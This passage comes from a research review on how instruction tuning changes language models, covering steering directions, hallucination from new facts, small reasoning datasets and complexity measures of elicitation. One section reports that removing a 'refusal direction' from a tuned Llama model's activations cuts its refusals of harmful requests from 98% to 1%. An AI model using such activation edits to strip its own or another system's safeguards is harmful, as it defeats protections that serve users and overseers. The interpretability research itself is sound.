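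The maps for the base and tuned versions of the Llama models had correlations between 0.98 and 1.00. The researchers had set the lower half of each map's range to zero, which may make the maps look more alike, but the largest effects clearly occurred in similar places. Copying activations from the base model into a tuned one almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Tuning had therefore kept the old representations usable while adding new ones.

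They then calculated a direction for truth by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Adding this direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, can change whether the model labels a statement true or false. In the tuned Llama models, the direction calculated from the base model worked about as well as the one calculated from the tuned model itself. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift, the effects of the two directions differed by at most 0.04 on each of six sets of statements.

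Refusal gave a different result. Du and colleagues found a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, then removed it to prevent refusals or added it to cause them. The table gives the share of answers that began with a typical refusal phrase.

| Llama-3.1-8B version and test | No intervention | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully tuned, harmful requests, direction removed | 98% | 1% | 95% |
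| Fully tuned, harmless requests, direction added | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Demonstrations only, harmful requests, direction removed | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Demonstrations only, harmless requests, direction added | 1% | 100% | 85% |

The base model's refusal direction had little effect on the fully tuned model, so that model must represent refusal differently. But the base model could refuse before any tuning. It refused 21% of the harmful requests, and its refusal direction also caused refusals in the version tuned only on demonstrations.

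Tuning can also change how strongly a model uses an existing mechanism. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) studied the attention heads that determine whether a model follows a claim in the prompt or what it learned in training. Tuning preserved this mechanism in three model families, yet the tuned models rejected brief false claims far more often than the base models did. The difference disappeared when the same claim appeared in a coherent passage with apparent evidence. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) identified four neurons in a tuned model that compensate when researchers disable other neurons. The same four neurons also compensate in its base model.

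*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measures one such increase, in heads that help Llama-3.1-8B agree with a user's opinion. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. This comparison exaggerates the increase because the heads were chosen by their strength after tuning. Across all the early heads, the fitted slope was 1.33, which suggests an increase of about a third.

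### An assistant before assistant training

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked whether base models also contain something like an assistant's character. They had three tuned models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the model's normal manner, with consultants and reviewers among the closest and ghosts and bards among the least close.

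The Assistant Axis is the average activation over the model's normal answers minus the average over the roles. Adding this direction to the models' activations, or subtracting it, changed how they behaved. When asked to play an economist and say where it came from, Qwen 3 32B normally named the company that developed it. With the direction subtracted, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

Lu and colleagues then used axes from tuned models to steer the base models Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. A base model cannot reliably answer questions about itself, so they had each model continue phrases such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 continuations of each phrase at every steering strength. When steered towards the assistant end of the axis, the models still described people, but with more therapists and consultants, fewer people with a religious purpose,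 and more traits such as kindness. They conclude that the assistant inherits much of its character from helpful people in the pretraining text, and acquires other associations, including being an AI, later.

Steering the base models provides stronger evidence than their finding that the main differences between roles were nearly identical in the base and tuned versions of Gemma. In that comparison, both versions processed the same answers, written by the tuned version, so some of the similarity must come from the text. But even the steering experiment concerns only the model's character. A base model that describes itself as a helpful consultant might still respond to a request for a recipe with another request instead of a recipe.

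Base models also vary in how much they can do with such a direction. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered seven pairs of base and tuned models towards using analogies. On its combined score, the base version of Qwen-2.5-14B reached 3.05 and the tuned version 3.14. Tuning added 0.77 to Llama-3.1-8B's base score of 2.35, and between 1.99 and 2.54 to the scores of the Gemma-2 models. The paper attributes this variation to pretraining. That is plausible, since some developers add instruction data to pretraining, but comparing finished models from different companies can't isolate the cause.

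### Does a small change mean that nothing new was learned?

Similar weights and activations before and after tuning do not show that tuning only brought out existing abilities. A small change can bring out an ability the model already had. For example, if a network works out the right answer but multiplies it by 0.001 before the output, raising that one weight to 1 makes the answer appear. But a small change can also add something new. In the research from which Du and colleagues adapted their method for locating knowledge, targeted changes to a model's weights altered individual facts.

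Small models can show this in more detail. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) pretrained a one-layer model on associations between subjects and attributes, then trained it to use those associations in sequences with worked examples. The second stage included only some of the subjects, but the model could then handle the others too. The attention weights that stored the associations hardly changed. The knowledge came from pretraining, but the model learned a new way to use it, so neither "elicited" nor "acquired" fully describes the result.

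Conversely, a large change in the weights can leave every ability as it was. If two neurons in a feed-forward layer swap places, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the weights at those positions may be completely different, but the network computes exactly the same function. Tuning is unlikely to shuffle neurons this way, but the example shows that distance between weights does not measure ability. The number of weights that training is allowed to change does not measure ability either, and it also differs from how much information those weights absorb.

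Interventions are more informative, but what they show depends on whether researchers transfer from the base model to the tuned one or the reverse. When base activations work in a tuned model, as in the experiments on knowledge, the tuned model can still use what pretraining supplied. When a part taken from a tuned model improves a base model, as with the head that avoids repetition, that part contributes to the behaviour, but it may carry something learned in tuning. The best evidence that the ability existed before tuning would come from a direction found in the base model alone. For instance, researchers could compare a base model's activations when it happens to answer a request with its activations when it writes another request instead, then add the difference on new prompts. If the model began to answer reliably, it would have done so without anything from a tuned model. Du and colleagues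 left instruction following for future work, partly because it is hard to define and to verify in a base model.

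## What can instruction data add that pretraining did not supply?

A model may have learned something new during tuning even if its weights barely changed. A more direct test than comparing weights is to train the model on content it lacks, then check what it learned and what else changed. Facts suit this test because a model can't work out which county a small town is in if it has never read about the town. Skills are harder to test because it is difficult to show that the base model lacks them. A model that usually fails at a mathematics problem may still solve it once in fifty attempts.

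### Facts the base model did not know

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as true. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on demonstrations that contain new facts makes a model hallucinate more. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

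They first sorted the questions into four groups by how well the base model knew the answers. To do this, they put each question into ten prompts, each with four worked examples, and collected the most probable answer and 16 partly random ones from each prompt, for a total of 170 answers per question.

| Group | Answers from the base model | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer was right in all ten prompts | 24% |
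| Maybe known | The most probable answer was right in some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some of the random answers were right | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers was right | 36% |

They then tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving out the unknown examples gave almost the same accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had memorised everything, and the more unknown facts it had learned, the lower its test accuracy was.

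None of the test questions appeared in training, so the answers had to come from pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues fitted an equation to the results:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k is the number of known examples the model has learned and u the number of unknown ones, each divided by the size of the training set. If half of the examples are unknown, learning the known half adds about 3.7 points and learning the unknown half removes about 4.2.

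The damage is clearest in models trained on a single group of facts.

| Facts in training | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, best stopping point | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
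| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes through unknown facts, the model got 44% of the highly known questions wrong, although the base model had answered them correctly with every prompt.

The second row bears on the superficial alignment hypothesis. Highly known facts show the format of an answer just as well as maybe known ones, yet training on maybe known facts gave better results. Accuracy on maybe known test questions was 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that tuning teaches more than style or format. That seems right, but here tuning made the model better at recalling facts it already had, which is still elicitation.

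### Why new facts damage old ones

Several researchers, including John Schulman of OpenAI in 2023, had suggested a mechanism before this experiment. Suppose a demonstration places Benedict in Hubbard County, but the pretraining data never mentioned Benedict. Training still raises the probability of that answer, so the model may learn a more general habit of naming a plausible place whether or not it has learned the right one.

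Two of Gekhman and colleagues' results fit this explanation. First, learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question that were missing from the training data. A model trained on where places are, for example, might do worse on who founded a company. Second, replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know" kept accuracy from falling on the questions the model answered. With ordinary answers, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. With the replacements, at both points, the model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered. But it declined about four questions in ten, including some it would have got right, so it answered only about 36% of all the questions correctly.

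The experiment used a single model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated it with two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026). With the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the training data rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned 8,000 unknown facts. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

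They also tested the proposed mechanism by teaching models that invented places were in real countries. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model could not have known either kind of fact, so both kinds of name should have caused the harm if it came from learning to answer regardless of knowledge. The table shows results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the average cosine similarity to real cities in the base model's last layer.

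| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new facts, the drop was 39 points for name-like places and at most 4 points for random identifiers, although the model learned both sets completely.

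Kaplan and colleagues explain this as interference. In their account, the weights link an internal representation of each subject to its answer. Learning a new fact changes the score of an answer for an old subject by

δ = η × a × ρ,

where η is the learning rate, a measures how strongly the new fact favours that answer, and ρ is the overlap between the representations of the new subject and the old one. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece. Learning the same about "Loc_fcfb46ee" has much less effect on Milan. Kaplan and colleagues use the account to predict which names will do most damage, without trying to predict how much.

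This is good evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting, but it doesn't rule out the earlier explanation. Random identifiers look so unlike names that a model could learn to guess about them without learning to guess about real places. Interference between similar names also doesn't obviously explain why facts about locations would damage answers about founders. The two explanations may cover different errors. Kaplan and colleagues measured facts the model had known. For questions a model could never answer, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier research in which tuned models gave responses like those paired with unfamiliar questions in their training data. We would expect this if demonstrations had taught them to answer even when they didn't know.

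Learning new facts doesn't have to cause this much damage. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model. The model learned nearly as many new facts as before, and its accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points. In another version, they trained only the attention weights. The model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on old facts stayed at 93%. Learning how to answer is thus at least partly separable from learning the answers.

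Ordinary instruction data causes a milder version of the problem. Training the smallest Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples raised its win rate from 38.8% to 50.5% but lowered its accuracy on a set of factual questions from 82.0% to 79.5%. When training changed only the attention weights, the win rate reached 47.2% and factual accuracy rose to 86.0%. So tuning can make old knowledge easier to use, but some of this benefit disappears when the same training also stores new facts.

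### Examples that tuning fails to teach

Gekhman and colleagues needed 50 passes over the training data to make their model memorise everything. Developers usually stop much earlier, and their models may never learn some of the demonstrations. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, trained models until the loss stopped improving, then tested them on their own training examples. Across ten datasets, the models failed to learn an average of 15.3% of the examples.

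Xue and colleagues turned each example into a multiple-choice question so that the answers would be easy to score. For instance, an answer that defined deep learning became one of four definitions. They counted an example as unlearned if the model chose correctly in fewer than a fifth of its attempts. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so in many of these cases the model was probably biased toward a wrong answer. But the models had trained on writing answers, and a model that can write the right answer may still fail to pick it from a list. The 15.3% is therefore only a rough estimate of what the models had not learned.

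Xue and colleagues identify five causes. The base model may lack knowledge that the example depends on, or may have learned something that contradicts it. Other examples in the dataset may contradict it, later examples may overwrite it, or training may stop before the model has learned a rare pattern.

Researchers tested the first cause, missing knowledge, by collecting documents about the facts the model lacked. They mixed these with four times as much general text, continued pretraining on the mixture, and repeated the original tuning. Accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests rose by between 9.4% and 14.1%, while tuning for longer helped very little. Fixing the other problems brought smaller gains, mostly between 1 and 3 points. When a demonstration assumes knowledge the model lacks, training on documents that explain the subject seems to work better than repeating the demonstration.

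### Skills that improve with more examples

Zhou and colleagues found that adding more data did not make LIMA's answers more helpful. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead tested tasks whose answers can be checked. They tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples each of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multihop questions. A multihop question, such as which government post the actress in a certain film held, requires several facts in turn.

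Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D approximately as a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b depends on the model and the task. If b were 8, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.33, so a score of 30% would become 40% and then, with another tenfold increase, 53%. The pattern was less regular for instruction following than for the other tasks. It also can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Still, it is very different from a curve that goes flat after a thousand examples. The mathematics result was similar on GSM1k, a private set of new problems in the style of GSM8K, so leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation.

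Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the errors of Llama 3 models, separating errors of style from errors of reasoning. Most of the improvement in format came within the first 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size, which was 7,500 examples for mathematics.

They also trained two copies of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples each, one on LIMA's data and the other on examples of the task itself. GPT-4o judged which model's answers were better, using the prompt from *LIMA*.

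| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge preferred LIMA model | Judge preferred task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multihop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong. Its answers read like a chatbot's, while the other model wrote terse steps. LIMA's good results with human judges are therefore weak evidence that 1,000 general examples are enough for mathematics.

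The task data may have produced the accuracy gap without teaching the model arithmetic. Those examples also showed the model how to divide a problem into smaller questions and mark the final answer, and a base model might be able to do the rest. The comparison shows that general demonstrations did not bring out this ability well, wherever it came from.

### Using information from after pretraining

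Raghavendra and colleagues next asked whether tuning helps a model use new knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended. For each event, they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a question that needed a further step, such as who that artist's father is.

The study compared the base model with a version tuned on 2,700 older questions that required it to recall a fact and then reason from it. Each model received the news either through training on the direct questions and their answers or as text in the prompt.

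| Model and source of the news | Direct questions | Questions with a further step |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no news | 8% | 12% |
| Tuned, no news | 32% | 27% |
| Base, trained on the news | 65% | 37% |
| Tuned, trained on the news | 81% | 55% |
| Base, news in the prompt | 49% | 34% |
| Tuned, news in the prompt | 86% | 71% |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that tuning for reasoning makes a model better at absorbing new knowledge. But the first two rows show that the tuned model was already well ahead before either model had seen the news. Training on the news raised the base model's score on the harder questions by 25 points and the tuned model's by 28, a small difference. The direct questions were the ones used in training, so high scores on them may reflect memorisation.

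The evidence is stronger from tests that put the news in the prompt. There, the model tuned for reasoning gained 44 points on the harder questions, twice as many as the base model. The base model scored 34%, a version tuned on LIMA's data scored 48%, and the model tuned for reasoning scored 71%. So general demonstrations helped the model use information it had just received, and practice at combining facts helped more. The base and tuned models had the same facts in their prompts, so this part of the improvement came from how they used them.

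### Copying a stronger model

Many instruction datasets contain answers written by a stronger model, which might be expected to pass on some of that model's abilities. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training GPT-2 and two LLaMA models on answers from ChatGPT. The broad dataset had about 50,000 conversations users had shared online and roughly 37,000 other examples.

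The results looked impressive at first. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA base model also used one 13% of the time, and the trained model did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same request used a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 classified the tone as authoritative in 57% of the base model's answers and 98% of the trained model's.

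Models trained on ChatGPT's answers did not get better at knowledge tests or coding. Adding more ChatGPT data did not help, but starting from a larger base model did. On a question about machine learning, the trained model copied the layout of ChatGPT's answer, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the content completely wrong.

Gudibande and colleagues also tried a narrower dataset of 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of a test called Natural Questions. ChatGPT itself scored 31% on that test.

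| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad ChatGPT data | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 similar questions | 22% | 27% |

The narrow data closed about two-thirds of the larger model's gap to ChatGPT. Six thousand answers can cover only a tiny part of Wikipedia, so they probably helped mainly by teaching the model to give the short answers the test required. Answer format would also explain part of the loss from the broad data. The test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so a conversational paragraph that contains the right name can be marked wrong. InstructGPT's demonstrations had lowered GPT-3's score on DROP in a similar way, and examples in the prompt had restored it.

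Gudibande and colleagues therefore describe tuning as a light way of extracting knowledge from a model. Their result can be reconciled with that of Raghavendra and colleagues. Broad conversational data contains few examples of any particular skill, so it mostly changes the model's style, whereas thousands of examples of one task can greatly improve performance on it.

### A few long worked solutions

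In early 2025, two groups reported large gains in mathematics from very small datasets of long solutions that included explicit checks and second attempts.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that existing models could solve easily, leaving 817. They collected solutions from official sources, human experts and models such as DeepSeek-R1, and kept those that explained and checked each step. They then tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these solutions. The table gives its accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American school competition, and on MATH500, a broader set of competition problems.

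| Starting model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 100,000 from NuminaMath | 6.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 114,000 from OpenThoughts | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 from LIMO | 57.1% | 94.8% |
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | 817 from LIMO | 10.0% | 60.4% |

OpenThoughts also consists of solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and it raised the AIME score almost as much as LIMO's data did. NuminaMath's solutions, which Ye and colleagues call uncurated, made the model worse. The kind of solution evidently mattered far more than the number of examples. Ye and colleagues also ranked solutions to the same 500 problems by quality, and training on the best solutions gave AIME scores about 15 points higher than training on the worst.

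Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tuned the same Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Their software could make the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which raised its AIME score from 50% to 57% with no further change to the weights. The reasoning in the first version of their data came from Google's Gemini, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a later version used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 instead. Both groups therefore partly copied stronger models, but they copied complete working, whereas Gudibande and colleagues had copied finished answers.

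The gains extended beyond mathematics. LIMO's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48.0% to 66.7%. The model can't have learned much biology or chemistry from a few hundred mathematics problems. More likely, it learned to work for longer and check its results, and so made better use of its knowledge from pretraining.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the s1 result that the ability to reason is already latent in the pretrained weights. But s1 and LIMO both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been through all of its developer's post-training, so the ability may have come partly from there. The small number of examples can also understate the amount of training data. LIMO's training allowed up to 16,384 tokens per example, so its 817 examples could total as many as 13 million tokens, over 20 times the length of all InstructGPT's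 demonstrations.

The last row of the table suggests that the method depends on earlier training. Qwen1.5 has the same size and architecture as Qwen2.5, but Ye and colleagues say its pretraining data was much weaker in mathematics and code. After training on the same 817 examples, it solved only 10.0% of the AIME problems. This fits their view that a few examples are enough only when the model already has the necessary knowledge. However, the two models had also received different post-training, and the table gives their scores only after training on LIMO's data, so we can't tell how much the older model improved. A cleaner test would use base models with known amounts of worked reasoning in their pretraining, such as checkpoints from before and after Olmo 3's mid-training.

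Some of LIMO's 57.1% on the 2024 AIME may also reflect familiarity with the competition, since Ye and colleagues drew on past AIME exams when choosing problems. LIMO scored lower on the 2025 AIME, at 44.6%, according to the project's page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025). The two exams may differ in difficulty, though, and 44.6% is still far above the starting model's 16.5% on the 2024 exam.

### Do tuned models reason worse than base models?

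Tuning might damage reasoning as well as factual recall, and Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* that it often does. On GSM8K, without worked examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama3-70B scored 90.82% and the tuned version 58.15%. The base model also scored higher in six other pairs out of eight.

Munjal and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right, but the attempts were generated quite differently for the base and tuned models. For the base models, the software began each attempt with a different first token, so the solutions could vary widely. For the tuned models, it sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which removes nearly all randomness. At that setting, a token with a probability of 60% becomes over 3,000 times as likely as an alternative with 40%. The tuned models'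 20 attempts therefore amounted to little more than one.

Twenty varied attempts make a model much more likely to solve a problem. If the attempts were independent, a model with an 11% chance of solving each problem per attempt would solve about 90% of the problems at least once. Real problems differ in difficulty and attempts are not independent, so the base model's accuracy in one attempt was probably well above 11%, but it could still have been far below 90%.

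The prompts and the scoring differed too. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format. The base models could write freely, and a separate small model then picked out the answer. This may explain why the tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 84.84% without worked examples, while that of Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, scored 67.63%. The far smaller model is unlikely to be better at school mathematics.

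With eight worked examples in the prompt, the tuned Llama3-70B rose to 91.51%, only 3.86 points behind the base model. In other tests, models showed no such need for examples. On a sample of GSM8K in *GSM-SEM* (2026), nine models averaged 89.86% without examples and 89.57% with eight. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) argues that prompts without examples can work better for tuned models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3 70B scored 86.9% without examples on MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems.

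There may also be an error in the data. On a test of medical calculations, the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have scores identical to two decimal places in six of seven categories, which is very unlikely for two unrelated models.

Munjal and colleagues left identical sampling for future work and do not claim to show what instruction tuning causes. The 32.67 points therefore do not measure lost reasoning ability. The more useful finding is that large base models could correctly answer nearly every GSM8K problem within 20 varied attempts.

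### Does slow improvement mean that a skill is new?

That finding helps defenders of elicitation answer Raghavendra and colleagues. Making an occasional success more frequent can be slow. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 20% of its attempts, and each tenfold increase in examples doubles the odds of success. Its accuracy would keep rising with more data, to 33%, then 50%, then 67%, even though the model could solve such problems from the start. Others reply with information theory, asking how much information the extra examples could have given the model.

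Nathan Lambert, who wrote the RLHF Book, is among those who think post-training does more than adjust style. The evidence on skills supports this. Training on LIMA's data and on GSM8K's both gave Llama-3-8B a consistent way of answering, but the resulting models differed by more than 30 points in accuracy. Post-training could still go beyond style without adding a new skill. It may elicit a skill the model already had by making a rare success reliable, which is a large change for anyone who uses the model.

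The elicitation reply needs a limit on attempts, such as the finite budget that Li and Liu propose, and under such a limit some results point to acquired abilities. PaLM 2-S provides the clearest case, since it learned facts that it had failed to give in all 170 attempts. Munjal and colleagues' data contain a possible example for skills. On Math-500, the base version of Llama3-3B solved 29.0% of the problems within 20 varied attempts, while the tuned version solved 67.2% with nearly identical attempts. A second scoring program gave 33.6% and 64.2%. The base model solved far fewer problems even though its more varied attempts gave it an advantage. However, the developer's post-training may have included much more than demonstrations, and the software may have had more trouble extracting the base model's answers. The base model might also solve more problems in a thousand attempts than in 20.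 Giving a thousand attempts to the base models that Raghavendra and colleagues used, before any tuning, would show how much of their improvement was possible without it.

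## How can the elicited share be measured?

People who disagree about the superficial alignment hypothesis often accept the same results. Raghavendra and colleagues found that mathematics scores kept rising over thousands of examples, and they counted this against the hypothesis. A defender can reply that a few thousand examples are very little data compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. Both readings are possible because Zhou and colleagues never precisely defined "knowledge" and "capabilities". The rising scores are evidence against the hypothesis if having a capability means that a handful of examples brings a model to its best score, but they may support it if having a capability means only that a small amount of added data brings the model to a good score.

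### The length of the shortest program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make the idea of a small addition precise by counting bits. In their definition, a task consists of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring answers. For school mathematics, an input is a word problem, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The complexity of task T at score d, given a model with weights θ, is

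C(T, d | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ d },

where P is a program that can use the model and score(P, θ) is its average score. The complexity is thus the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the score with the model's help.

The hypothesis says that, for many complex tasks of practical interest, a short program can reach a high score by using a pretrained model. A task is complex if no short program could reach that score without the model. This excludes cases like the shop's telephone number, because its ten digits take only about 33 bits and a short program can contain them. A model that learns the number from one demonstration therefore doesn't support the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information a model contains about a task as the task's complexity without the model minus its complexity with the model. For a new telephone number, the difference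 is about zero.

No method can compute this complexity in general. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish. But any program that reaches the score sets an upper bound, so if a 5,000-bit program works, the complexity is at most 5,000 bits.

The researchers therefore looked for short Python programs, which they obtained from prompts, training data and adapters. They counted the script and any data it needed toward each program's length, but not the model's weights, the software libraries or the work of finding the program.

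A prompting program stores a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, as in URIAL. The model itself compresses this text, using about −log₂ p bits for text to which it assigns probability p, so more probable text takes less space. In the invented example, the answer "Paris" had a probability of 0.01 before training, so it would take 6.6 bits.

A program can also store compressed training examples. It decompresses a batch, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to decompress the next batch. As the model gets better at predicting the examples, later batches take fewer bits to store.

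The last kind of program stores an adapter, the set of small matrices that LoRA trains. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the smallest adapter has 8,192 numbers, which take 131,072 bits at 16 bits each. A model has many weight matrices, so adapters make long programs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also used a variant that learns how many numbers to keep and how precisely to store them.

### How many bits the tests needed

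The researchers tested SmolLM3 and two Olmo 3 models on GSM8K, English-to-French translation and IFEval. They used checkpoints from before mid-training, which introduces instruction data. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

| Pretrained model | Test | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 1.2 million bits | 78.4% |
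| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 5 million bits | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | Translation | 3,992 bits | 34.4 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | 25 million bits | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3-3B | GSM8K | 50 billion bits | 58.4% |

Without adaptation, none of the three models solved more than 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 545 bytes (4,360 bits), about the length of a short paragraph, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Most of the best programs at the shortest lengths were prompts, and a prompting script alone took 3,704 bits. If this program was also a prompt, it had only about 650 bits left for examples, which is far too little to teach arithmetic, so Olmo3-32B must have learned it in pretraining. An even shorter program raised Olmo3-7B's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4, much as examples in the prompt had helped the base model that Wei and colleagues tested.

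Raising Olmo3-32B's score by another six points took about 275 times as many bits, and even the longest programs did not do much better. Vergara-Browne and colleagues base their reply to Raghavendra and colleagues on this result. Their definition includes a target score, and a task can need little information for a good score but a great deal for a nearly perfect one. Slow improvement at the top is therefore compatible with the hypothesis at lower scores. The critics may still be right that a model needs much more information to reach the highest scores, so the two sides disagree mainly about how high a model must score to count as having the capability.

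Olmo3-7B reached its best IFEval score with a program of about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. The best score from randomly initialised weights was 26.6%, presumably because even meaningless text can satisfy a rule such as "do not use commas". Pretraining therefore raised the best reachable score by about 42 points, but the program was thousands of times longer than the best short prompts.

Some of these bounds are probably very loose. SmolLM3's 50 billion bits correspond to 16 bits for each of its roughly three billion weights, so the program apparently stored the entire tuned model. The GSM8K training data took about 30 million bits. A program that stored this data and repeated the training exactly would produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long.

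Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared these models with their post-trained versions. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The researchers describe this as a collapse in complexity, which fits the idea that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. SmolLM3's best score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

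But a short program for a post-trained model doesn't show where the ability came from. Post-training may have added information to the weights that the program had to supply for the pretrained model. Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens, and both model families were trained on data for GSM8K and IFEval during that stage. The researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of the effect, and added tests of translation and natural language inference to separate it out. The comparison also includes the effects of mid-training, because the pretrained checkpoints came before it and the post-trained ones after.

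The definition also leaves open how short a program must be for adaptation to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cutoff, so they report the whole trade-off between length and score. With a limit of 10,000 bits, adapting Olmo3-32B to score 72.2% on GSM8K would count as superficial, but adapting Olmo3-7B to score 68.5% on IFEval would not, unless someone found a much shorter program for it.

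### Counting trained weights

Researchers can also limit what training can add by letting it change very few weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits. These numbers are also upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might recover as much with fewer.

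*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went further with TinyLoRA. This method prepares fixed random changes to a model's weight matrices and trains only a few numbers that control how strongly to apply them. Many matrices can share the same numbers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with both reinforcement learning and demonstrations.

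| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

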